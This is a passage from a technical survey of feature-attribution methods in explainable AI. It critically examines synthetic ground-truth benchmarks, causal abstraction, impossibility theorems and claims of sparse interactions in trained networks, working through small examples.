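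*AttributionLab* sets every weight of its networks by hand. The main network takes images of coloured patches on a plain background, detects certain exact colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common colour. Adding or removing any patch pixel has the same effect on the count for its colour. *AttributionLab* concludes that all of these pixels are equally relevant, with a positive sign for the colour being explained and a negative sign for the others. A method passes if it reaches an F1 score of 0.5, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the attribution covers.

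| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passes if signs are ignored; fails on positive or negative pixels taken separately |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on the algorithm that divides the image into regions |
| IG and occlusion | Fail with a black baseline; pass with the background colour as baseline |
| Grad-CAM and two methods based on masks | Pass when only positive pixels count |

The result for IG is weaker evidence than it looks, because IG always gives a score of zero to pixels that match the baseline, and in this benchmark those are exactly the irrelevant pixels. The benchmark also does little to settle how to divide credit for an interaction. A count is a sum over pixels, so once we accept the background as the baseline, most rules for dividing credit between whole pixels give the same attributions for it.

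*AttributionLab* also tests faithfulness measures by adding channels that make the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. One measure, insertion, adds pixels back in order of their scores. Adding the channels reduced the correlation between its ranking of methods and the ranking by known answers from 0.42 to 0.02. For deletion, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. These drops support the earlier objection to tests that rely on unfamiliar inputs.

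Failure on a hand-built network disproves the claim that a method works on every network of that type, but success is not evidence that it works on trained networks. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its hand-built networks do not fully resemble trained ones.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead use trained models and calculate the true explanation from the model. They explicitly choose truth about the model over truth about the data. Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds, and the true score of a part, such as a wing, is how much the model's output drops when they remove it. The method they build on includes birds with missing parts in the training data, so the altered images resemble images the model was trained on. They also turn the birds' outlines into time series and use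 a third dataset with three numerical features.

This fixes scores as well as a set of features, but its formula for the true score is the same as occlusion's. For OR at (1, 1), it gives a "ground truth" of (0, 0), since removing either feature changes nothing. For the running example g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, it gives (1, 1). Any method that satisfies completeness must disagree with both answers, because its scores must sum to the difference between the output and its baseline, which is 1 in each case.

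The choice of formula also affects the results. For the numerical data, the true score is the change in output when a feature falls by one step out of 100. This is nearly the definition of a slope, so the gradient's high similarity to the true scores (0.980, where 1 is perfect) is not surprising. IG reached 0.642 and KernelSHAP 0.601. On the silhouettes, where the interventions remove whole parts, no method exceeded 0.380, and the differences between methods were much smaller than the variation from image to image. LIME had the lowest similarity there (0.293) but the best score (0.932) on another measure, which tests whether the attribution separates relevant from irrelevant pixels. So even when the true scores are known, the ranking of methods depends on how researchers measure the distance from them.

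*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) claims that the correct features for its task are provably unique. Models answer questions about a grid of coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. The correct features are the targets (here, the red squares to the left) and the anchor (the blue circle). According to the proof, changing any other object cannot change the answer.

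That is true only if the change does not create a new target. For example, turning a green square on the left into a red one would raise the count. Uniqueness can also fail when the question is whether any red square is to the left of the circle. If there are two, either one is enough for the answer "yes", as in the OR example. If there are none, the answer "no" depends on every object failing to match the description. The proof determines a set of features but not their scores, and it concerns the logic of the question rather than the model that answers it.

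Belsare and colleagues trained one model on data that required it to use positions, and another on data where counting all the red squares gave the right answer. The second model was perfectly accurate on its own kind of data, but its accuracy fell to 49% when the grids contained red squares in the wrong places, and to 8% on harder questions with two anchors. This is good evidence that the second model ignores positions. The first model's high accuracy rules out the shortcuts that the designers considered, but it does not establish which features the model uses.

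The pair of models allows a more modest test, since an explanation should differ between two models that reason differently. MultiViz, a gradient-based method, put about 44% of its attribution on the correct objects for both models. MultiSHAP, based on Shapley values, put 69% there for the shortcut model and 62% for the other. Belsare and colleagues regard both results as failures. But in the data designed for the shortcut, every red square is a true target, so a faithful map of the shortcut model should highlight the targets too. The test is more convincing on grids with red squares in the wrong places, because a faithful map of the shortcut model should also highlight those squares.

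### Whether the mechanism could decide

The benchmarks treat a model mainly as a function from inputs to outputs. Looking inside the network might provide a reason to choose between explanations that this function leaves tied. Consider two networks for OR:

- Sequential: h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the answer is yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1/4.
- Symmetric: h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the answer is yes if h is above 1/4.

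At (1, 1), the sequential network has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The whole signal passes through h₁, which depends only on x₁, and this is a reason to prefer {x₁} to {x₂}. There is no such reason in the symmetric network, because the two features play the same role.

To test claims about the inside of a network, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed an approach called causal abstraction from 2021 onwards. It checks whether a network behaves like a simpler algorithm even when someone interferes with its intermediate steps. For the sequential network, the test works as follows:

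1. Write down an algorithm. Here it computes M = (x₂ AND NOT x₁) and answers yes if x₁ or M is 1.
2. Match each intermediate variable with a part of the network. Here M corresponds to h₂.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record h₂.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace h₂ with the recorded value. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.
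5. Make the same replacement of M in the algorithm and compare the two answers.
6. Repeat for all pairs of inputs. If the answers always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this matching.

With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), the recorded h₂ is 1. Putting it into the base run gives 0 + 1 = 1, so the network outputs yes. In the algorithm, M becomes 1 and the output is also yes. The network and the algorithm give the same output for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

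A simpler algorithm sets M to x₂. It also computes OR correctly on every input, so comparing ordinary outputs could not rule it out. But with base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), M becomes 1 and the algorithm outputs yes, while h₂ is 0 in the source run and the network outputs no. The algorithm fails on 2 of the 16 pairs, so the test rejects it. Interventions inside the network can therefore distinguish explanations that fit its outputs equally well.

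### Many mechanisms for one network

Two results from 2025 show that this usually leaves more than one explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on Boolean functions and listed every candidate explanation of certain kinds. They found many circuits (parts of a network) that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and many ways to interpret the same circuit as logic gates. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit it in several places.

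Redundancy is one reason a network can have more than one smallest circuit. Suppose a network computes OR twice, in two separate units, and outputs 1 if either unit is on. Either unit alone reproduces the function, so there are two equally small circuits, just as {x₁} and {x₂} are equally small sufficient subsets when both inputs are 1.

Explanations can also differ because they describe the network at different levels of detail. In the symmetric network, we can interpret h as the number of features that are 1, or as whether any feature is 1. Both interpretations pass every interchange intervention. They are compatible because the second is a coarser version of the first, whereas explanations that point to different units disagree about where the computation happens.

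Denis Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem. A network may spread one variable over many units, so researchers often use an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into an algorithm's variables and back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The main one is that different inputs produce different activations.

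To see how this works, add a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₂), to the sequential network and let the output ignore it.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every input now has its own row of activations, so a flexible map can identify the input from them. To replace M = x₂, the map recovers the base input, changes its x₂ to the source's value and writes the new input's activations. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), it writes the row for (0, 1), and the network outputs yes. The algorithm that failed the earlier test now passes on all 16 pairs because the map, which encodes the whole table, sets h₂ to the value of x₂ AND NOT x₁ for the new input. A perfect result is then evidence about the power of the map rather than the mechanism of the network.

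Sutter and colleagues confirmed this problem in language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences by naming the person who received something, which untrained models cannot do. With flexible maps, the algorithm for the task still reached 100% accuracy under interchange interventions.

### Restrictions that might restore a single answer

The simplest restriction is to match each variable with a single unit. This gives the right result for the sequential network, but it would rule out correct explanations of networks that spread a variable over many units.

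A common compromise is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations of a layer's activations. Justifying this restriction would require evidence that networks store their variables linearly, and even then it would not guarantee a single answer. In the three-unit network, suppose we replace the average of h₂ and h₃ with its value from the source run and keep their difference from the base run. This operation is linear, and the false algorithm with M = x₂ again passes all 16 pairs.

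The false algorithm passes partly because the replacement creates activations that no input produces. For base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), it sets h₂ to 1/2. Forbidding such activations would also disqualify the correct algorithm, because putting h₂ = 1 into a run on (1, 0) makes both h₁ and h₂ equal to 1, which no input does.

Other restrictions concern the explanation as a whole. We could prefer the simplest combination of algorithm and map, which would count against a map that performs most of the computation itself. The answer then depends on how we measure simplicity, and two copies of the same computation would still be equally simple. We could require the map to work on inputs that weren't used to choose it. That excludes a memorised table, but not a map that has learned to perform the task. Requiring one algorithm to account for every layer at once would remove some explanations that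 fit a single layer. None of these restrictions has been proved to guarantee a unique explanation for ordinary trained networks.

Even if a network had a unique mechanism, that mechanism would not determine its attribution scores. Suppose we knew that a network for g squares x₁, stores the result and multiplies it by x₂. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, this mechanism is compatible with both the Shapley value's (1/2, 1/2) and IG's (2/3, 1/3). To choose between them, we would need a rule that converts a sequence of operations into shares of the output, and causal abstraction does not provide one.

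## Impossibility theorems and the assumptions they need

People may want to use attribution scores to answer practical questions about a model, such as whether a higher income would lower a loan applicant's predicted risk, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's diagnosis. Scores could help answer these questions even if no single set of scores is correct, but several theorems show that scores with certain attractive properties cannot do so for every model.

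### Attribution as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat interpreting attribution scores as a hypothesis test. The user looks only at the scores to choose between two claims about how the model's output behaves near the input x when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay fixed. For recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a decision, the claims might be that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. For a spurious feature such as the watermark, they might be that the output stays constant and that it varies.

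Two numbers measure how well this works. For the claims "rising" and "falling", they are:

- Specificity: the lowest probability that the user answers "rising", over all models in the class that rise.
- Sensitivity: the lowest probability that the user answers "falling", over all models in the class that fall. (This has nothing to do with the sensitivity of an explanation to small changes in the input.)

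A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

In the worst case, then, no way of reading the scores beats guessing.

Their version of linearity applies only to models without interactions. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone. IG and SHAP with the marginal value function both satisfy this property and completeness, so the two properties are compatible. The theorem limits what can be learned from scores that have both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly reports the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity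 cannot coexist.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- Distant baseline: the feature can vary over an interval around x, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. A black image usually meets this condition.
- Rich model class: the class contains models that behave as either claim describes near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition if they are large enough, because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

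The second assumption is essential because a user who knows that the model is linear can divide a feature's score by its distance from the baseline to get its weight, which determines the effect of any small change to that feature.

### Two models with the same score

The proof constructs two models that share a score but behave differently near the input. Suppose there is one feature, with x = 1, a baseline of 0 and δ = 1/2. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever f does in between. For any score φ, we can build these two models:

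- Rising: the slope is 2φ − 1 from 0 to 1/2, and 1 from there on.
- Falling: the slope is 2φ + 1 from 0 to 1/2, and −1 from there on.

Both models change by φ between 0 and 1. For φ = 3, the rising model gains 2.5 and then 0.5, while the falling model gains 3.5 and then loses 0.5. A third model, whose slope is 2φ and then 0, has the same score but doesn't respond to the feature near x.

The rest of the proof takes three steps:

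1. If there are other features, let the model ignore them. By linearity, the score of the first feature stays φ.
2. Let p be the probability that the user answers "falling" after seeing these scores. It is the same for both models, because their scores are identical.
3. The user is right about the rising model with probability 1 − p and about the falling model with probability p. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, so their sum is at most 1.

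If the baseline is a distribution rather than a single point, the score is f(x) minus the average output over that distribution. Changing the function's slope outside the neighbourhood of x can give that average any value.

The models in this proof have no interactions, so the theorem does not depend on how a method divides interaction effects. The proof also covers occlusion, which violates completeness in general but gives the same scores as IG and the Shapley value when there are no interactions. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work, but their proof covers it when the features are independent, because the conditional and marginal value functions are then equal.

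In these examples the scores accurately describe how the output at x compares with the output at the baseline, but they fail when used to predict the effect of a small change. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, whereas here it fails in the one the user asked about.

### When the sign of a score misleads

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Consider f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline distribution whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6. The output is a − 1, and the average output at the baseline is 0.6a. Completeness therefore gives

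score = (a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1

slope at x = 2a − 1

For a = 1, the score is −0.6 but the slope is +1, so the score has the wrong sign. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time if we draw a from a standard Gaussian.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general version for axⁿ − x, in which the signs differ between 25% and 50% of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. Their calculation also requires the baseline to have a mean of 0, but they leave this condition out of the statement. With a single baseline at 0.8 and n = 2, for example, the average of x² is 0.64, but the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

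Someone who knew that the model had the form ax² − x could still use the score. The slope is positive exactly when the score is above −0.8, so moving the cutoff from 0 to −0.8 would give the right direction every time. The failure here comes from relying on the score's sign. The main theorem is stronger because it uses a richer class of models, for which no cutoff works.

A score of zero can mislead in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on a trial's overall result. The theorem does not apply directly to that case, because its proof needs a feature with a range of values, and a criterion is either in force or not. But a zero score can also mislead for binary features. In the small decision tree discussed earlier, x₁ had a SHAP score of 0 even though it was enough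 to guarantee the output.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and training may never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule this out, so they ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained 10 networks on each dataset from different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs per network.

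To find out how a network really behaved, they moved one feature to 20 values within 10% of its range on either side and recorded the outputs. They then compared the scores with the results on two tasks:

- Recourse: does the output tend to be higher when the feature rises than when it falls? The test answered yes if the score exceeded a cutoff.
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparable cases? The test answered yes if the size of the score exceeded a cutoff.

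Each test was repeated with 40 cutoffs to measure the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. SHAP and IG did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks but not on others. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

These results are weaker evidence about SHAP and IG than they seem, because the recourse test ignored whether each feature was above or below its baseline. In a linear model, a feature with a weight of 2 that is 1 below its baseline gets a score of −2, even though raising it raises the output. Many features fall below an average baseline, so the test could do poorly even on a linear model, where the score and the input together determine the weight exactly. This may also explain why IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since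 features are rarely below it. Repeating the test with each score divided by the feature's value minus its baseline would show how much of the failure comes from the scores themselves.

Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that for small enough changes to the input, the gradient perfectly separates models that barely respond from models that respond strongly, while complete and linear methods still fail. The claim about the gradient needs another condition, because how small the radius must be depends on the model. For any fixed radius, some function is flat at x but rises steeply within it. One radius works for the whole class if the rate at which slopes can change is limited across the class.

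Such a limit doesn't necessarily help complete methods. The functions x² − x and x − x² are both 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, a complete method gives both a score of 0 at x = 1. Their slopes there are +1 and −1, even though each function's slope changes by only 2 per unit of distance. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a user would need to know enough about the trained network to rule out one function in every such pair.

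### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a more direct approach, which is to evaluate the model at many points near the input. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when one feature rises by up to δ. The user picks n random values in that range and answers yes if any output differs from the original. If the output never changes, this test never answers yes, so its specificity is 1. If the slope never exceeds L in size, Bilodeau and colleagues give its sensitivity as

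1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

which approaches 1 as n grows.

This formula is too optimistic when the largest change is at the edge of the range. The output there may differ from the original over a stretch of length ε/L instead of 2ε/L, so the formula should use ε in place of 2ε. The correction matters most when several features change at once. For ten features with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity above 90%. If the largest change is in a corner of the region, random sampling needs about 22 million.

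A regular grid avoids this problem. With three evenly spaced values per feature, every point in the region is less than 0.01 from a grid point in each feature, so the user is certain to detect the change. This takes 3 evaluations for one feature and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten. The number still grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no querying strategy that relies only on a limit on the slope can avoid this.

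Querying the model takes little computation when the question is about one feature. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 evaluations per feature to find the true behaviour, while their SHAP estimates for tabular data averaged over 100 background examples and 500 feature subsets. Querying is therefore the better choice when the user has a precise question and access to the model. It replaces attribution for these tasks, but it doesn't show which attribution is correct, because it doesn't divide the output among the features.

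### Recourse against robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a different limit on recourse, one that doesn't involve completeness, linearity or a baseline. They consider two properties:

- Recourse sensitivity: if the user can reach a good enough outcome by moving at most a distance δ, the vector of scores points towards such an outcome.
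- Robustness: the scores are a continuous function of the input, so they never jump.

The definition of recourse sensitivity is permissive. The scores may have any positive scale and may point towards any outcome that is good enough. If the user cannot reach such an outcome, the scores may take any values.

Their example is a website that accepts a profile photograph if the squared difference between the average brightness of the background and that of the person is large enough. Let x be this difference before squaring, so that the photograph's score is f(x) = x². Suppose the user can change x by at most 1 and needs to raise f by at least 1/2.

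The user has to increase x at x = 1 and decrease it at x = −1. At x = 0, either direction works. At every x, some move is good enough, so a recourse-sensitive score can never be zero. But a continuous score that is positive at 1 and negative at −1 must be zero somewhere in between. So no score can be both recourse-sensitive and continuous.

The conflict depends on how large an increase in f the user needs. If f has to rise by 2, no allowed move achieves this when x is between −1/2 and 1/2, so the score can pass through zero there. The gradient, 2x, then satisfies both properties.

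The general theorem covers any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, provided that from some starting output, a different output can be good enough but the same output is not. The theorem also requires the input space to contain a line segment longer than δ along which the user is allowed to move. For every such measure, some continuous model has no attribution that is continuous and always provides recourse. SmoothGrad is continuous, so it sometimes gives a direction that doesn't help the user. Choosing the nearest input with a good enough outcome always provides recourse, but a small change in the user's input can change the advice abruptly.

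Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions, which in the photograph example could contain both "lighter" and "darker". They also give conditions on f under which a single continuous attribution is enough, and linear models are the simplest case. For the photograph, a set seems better than insisting on continuity, because the best advice changes at x = 0 and a jump there reflects the model accurately.

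### Constant scores and single-feature scores

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that piecewise linear models create another conflict. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region f(x) = w·x + b for some weights w and intercept b. An attribution method has "weak dependence" on the input if its scores depend only on w and b, so they are constant within each region. The gradient has this property.

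Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more loosely than usual. They require only that the output can be calculated from the scores and the input, or the difference between two outputs from the scores and inputs at both points. The scores don't have to add up to the output. They prove that no method satisfies both completeness and weak dependence for all piecewise linear models.

The gradients at two points do not determine how much a function changes between them. ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) both have slope 0 at x = 0 and slope 1 at x = 3, but between these points the first rises by 2 and the second by 1. More generally, n scores would have to encode n weights and an intercept, and no continuous rule can encode n + 1 freely varying numbers in n numbers without losing information.

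The intercept b causes the conflict. In a ReLU network without bias terms, f(x) = w·x in every region, so the gradient and the input are enough to calculate the output. For other networks, adding a separate score for b would resolve the conflict. The usual definition of completeness creates a more direct conflict, because the scores must add up to a total that changes with x and so cannot stay constant across a region where the output changes.

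Interactions between features cause a further difficulty for methods that give each feature one score. *Sum-of-Parts* (You et al., 2023) studies networks whose output is, by design, a sum of scores. It measures insertion error, the gap between the target function's output with only some features present and the sum of those features' scores. It proves a lower bound on the total insertion error for certain two-term polynomials. The paper describes the features as correlated, but the bound depends on interactions, because the error could be zero if each term involved only one feature.

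The running example g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) shows why, since no pair of scores matches its output for every set of features. With a zero baseline, the errors for the four sets of features are 0, |φ₁|, |φ₂| and |1 − φ₁ − φ₂|, which add up to at least 1 for any choice of scores.

*Sum-of-Parts* also reports that the lower bounds on total insertion and deletion error grow exponentially with the number of features. It computes the bounds numerically for different numbers of features, so the growth is observed only for those cases. A growing total also doesn't imply a growing average error, because the number of feature sets doubles with each new feature. If we add n − 2 features that g ignores, the smallest possible total error over all sets is 2ⁿ⁻², but the average error per set stays at 1/4. One way to avoid the error is to score groups of features, like the extra score for the pair that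 removed the infidelity for g.

### Rankings across retrained models

Caraker and colleagues ask a different question in their preprint of May 2026. They study rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, and ask whether one ranking can remain valid when engineers retrain the model. They define three properties:

- Faithful: if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher.
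- Stable: the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. This is unrelated to scores adding up to the output.

Their main assumption, the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, the first has the higher score in some model and the second has the higher score in another. The four-line proof starts from a complete ranking, which must put one of the two features first. Stability requires the same order for both models, but the scores in one of them have the opposite order, so the ranking cannot be faithful to that model.

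The proof is valid, but it doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness as defined here requires a strict order whenever the scores differ, which rules out ties. The two models therefore require opposite orders, which stability forbids. To make all three properties necessary, we can weaken faithfulness so that a ranking may declare a tie but must never contradict a model's order. A stable and weakly faithful ranking must then leave the pair tied, which violates completeness.

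Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-verified mathematics. The core theorem uses no axioms beyond the Rashomon property. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from this property, but not that trained models have it. Caraker and colleagues argue that random training makes the property inevitable if the procedure treats correlated features symmetrically, although they acknowledge that one step is informal.

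The quantitative results rest on further axioms, up to 16 in total. One axiom makes a feature's importance proportional to how often a tree model splits on it. Others specify how many splits each feature receives. Together, these axioms imply that the dominant feature in a group with correlation ρ gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the score of the others. For ρ = 0.9 this predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the measured ratios of split counts were between about 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Lean can verify that such a formula follows from its axioms even when the axioms describe real models poorly.

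Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 tree models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, partly because datasets with more features have more pairs that could change order. The preprint gives the survey's power to detect a 10% rate as 60% in one place and 32% in another, so its claim that the true rate is higher is hard to assess.

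The survey used tree models, so the 68% figure does not apply to deep networks. Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a dataset of real loans, two correlated features kept their order because one was clearly more important.

The practical concern is still reasonable, because in a simulation with 25 models, 43% of rejected loan applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores over retrained models and reporting ties between features that cannot be separated. This summary describes what the models have in common, but a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision. Each model's ranking can be faithful to that model, so the theorem does not show that the model's attributions are wrong.

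### Conflicts, assumptions and ways out

| Theorem | Properties in conflict | Main assumption | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilodeau and colleagues | Completeness and linearity, against beating guesswork about behaviour near x | Baseline outside the neighbourhood; model class rich enough to include the constructed models | Query the model directly, or restrict the model class |
| Fokkema and colleagues | Recourse sensitivity and continuity | Benefit depends only on outputs; the user can move along a segment longer than δ | Return several attributions, or restrict the model |
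| Srinivas and Fleuret | Completeness (in their looser sense) and weak dependence on the input | Piecewise linear model with intercepts | Use a network without biases, or score the intercept separately |
| You and colleagues | One score per feature and zero insertion error | Polynomial with interactions | Score groups of features |
| Caraker and colleagues | Faithfulness, stability and a full ranking (the first two already conflict as defined) | Retrained models order correlated features differently | Weaken faithfulness and allow ties, or explain one model at a time |

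## Whether trained networks are simple enough to explain exactly

The impossibility theorems assume a class of models broad enough to include cases such as two networks with the same score but opposite slopes. Training may never produce such networks. If someone proved that trained networks belong to a simpler class, some of the theorems would no longer apply to them, and an exact explanation of a prediction might be short enough to read.

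Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has worked towards such a proof in more than 20 papers. The group breaks a prediction into interaction effects d(S), which are the Harsanyi dividends from Shapley's proof, and argues that only a few matter for any given input.

### Exact reproduction is automatic

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, an earlier paper from the group, claims that interaction effects are faithful because they reproduce the network's output however we mask the input. Every function passes this test, because the definition of the effects guarantees it. Ten features give 1,024 masked inputs and 1,024 effects, counting the output with everything masked as the effect of the empty set. Even a network with random weights or a table of 1,024 random numbers passes.

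The effects are informative only if they are sparse (most are close to zero), because the explanation is then much shorter than the list of outputs it reproduces.

### Three conditions and a bound

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for sparsity. Let a(m) be the average rise in output above v(∅) when m of the n features are present.

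- Bounded order: no interaction effect involves more than M features, where M is less than n.
- Monotonicity: a(m) never falls as m grows.
- Gradual decline: for some constant p, a(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · a(m) whenever m′ ≤ m. If p = 1, masking half of the features must leave at least half of the average rise.

The proof works with A(k), the sum of the effects of all sets of k features:

1. A set of k features lies inside a random set of m features with a probability that depends only on k, m and n. So a(m) is a weighted sum of A(1), A(2) and so on.
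2. The second and third conditions keep a(m) between 0 and m^p · a(1). This limits A(k) to the order of n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term.
3. Let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. It is close to 0 when positive and negative effects cancel. The number of effects of order k with size τ or more is then at most |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

For small p and δ, this is far below the number of possible sets. But the three conditions don't control δ or η. The ratio |A(k)| / |η(k)| is the sum of the absolute effects, so step 3 only means that a fixed total cannot contain many large parts. To know η, we have to compute the effects that the theorem is supposed to count.

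For example, suppose a model has ten features and outputs 1 if any of the first nine is present. Then a(1) is 0.9 and a(m) is 1 from m = 2 onwards, so all three conditions hold with M = 9 and p = 0.2. Yet each of the 511 non-empty sets of those nine features has an effect of +1 or −1. Effects of the same order have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and the bound stays valid only because δ rises to almost 2.

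Ren and colleagues list high-order OR functions as an exception, saying that they violate the first condition. But the OR of these nine features doesn't violate it when M = 9 and there are ten features in total. The AND of the same nine features is sparse, with a single effect, yet it violates the third condition because masking any of them makes the output zero. So the three conditions aren't necessary for sparsity, and they are sufficient only if we also limit δ and η.

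### Counting effects in real networks

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, masking ten chosen words in each. They set M = 9 and counted effects larger than 5% of the largest one.

| Model | Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | Average number of large effects | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
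| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

Most of the 1,024 possible effects were therefore small. The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Sentences that violated monotonicity had more large effects, between 43 and 80 on average, but these were still fairly sparse. For contrast, the team trained a network to judge whether a string of ten digits contains an odd number of 1s. This task depends on every digit, and p rose to between 9.9 and 19.7.

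Two choices in the experiments favour sparsity. The team discarded sentences in which masking the ten words barely lowered the model's confidence or the predicted word was something like "the". They also adjusted each masked output by up to 4% of the total change in output, choosing the adjustments that made the effects small. They allowed for such errors because the effect of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in those outputs would give the effect an error with a standard deviation of 0.32. But after the adjustment, the counts describe a function that only approximates the network's outputs.

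We can estimate a(m) by sampling masks, so checking monotonicity and gradual decline approximately takes little computation. Checking bounded order and cancellation exactly takes 2ⁿ evaluations. These tests used M = 9 and n = 10, so the bounded-order condition excluded only one of 1,023 effects and was hardly a restriction.

### How masking creates or destroys sparsity

Sparsity also depends on the baseline. For the product x₁x₂…x₁₀ with every feature equal to 1, a baseline of 0 gives only one nonzero effect, that of all ten features together. With a baseline of 1/2, every nonempty set of features has the same effect, 1/1,024, so a 5% threshold counts all 1,023 of them as large. Changing the baseline alone therefore lengthens the explanation from one term, the fewest possible, to 1,023, the most possible.

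Ren and colleagues mention earlier work from their group that used sparsity to choose the baseline. This is a reasonable way to get a short explanation, but it makes sparsity partly a result of the analyst's search. Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the masked image regions on a digit-recognition task, from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, and found no clear effect on sparsity. This is reassuring about region size, but it doesn't show whether sparsity depends on the baseline values that replace the masked regions.

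Whether a network counts as simple also depends on the building blocks used to describe it. *ProxySPEX* (2025) draws on a separate line of research that describes the masked outputs by a Fourier transform, a sum of patterns that flip sign whenever one of their features is masked. It cites theoretical work finding that transformers have sparse Fourier descriptions of low order, and reports that an algorithm called SPEX uses these findings to handle about 1,000 features. But a function can have few Fourier terms and many interaction effects, or the reverse. The odd-or-even function of ten features needs only a constant and one Fourier pattern, but all 1,023 of its interaction effects are nonzero. The product above, with a zero baseline, has one interaction effect and 1,024 Fourier terms of equal size.

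### The 2026 version

The group added OR effects to the original interaction effects, which it calls AND effects, so that functions like the OR example can be described briefly. An OR effect counts when at least one feature in its set is present. Ten features now give 2,048 possible effects for 1,024 outputs, so many exact explanations exist, and the group looks for the one whose effects have the smallest total size.

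Choosing the explanation with the fewest effects or the smallest total size doesn't always give a single answer. The model x₁ + x₂ has two single-feature effects of 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, it also equals (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₁ OR x₂). Both explanations have two effects and a total size of 2, but only the second contains interactions.

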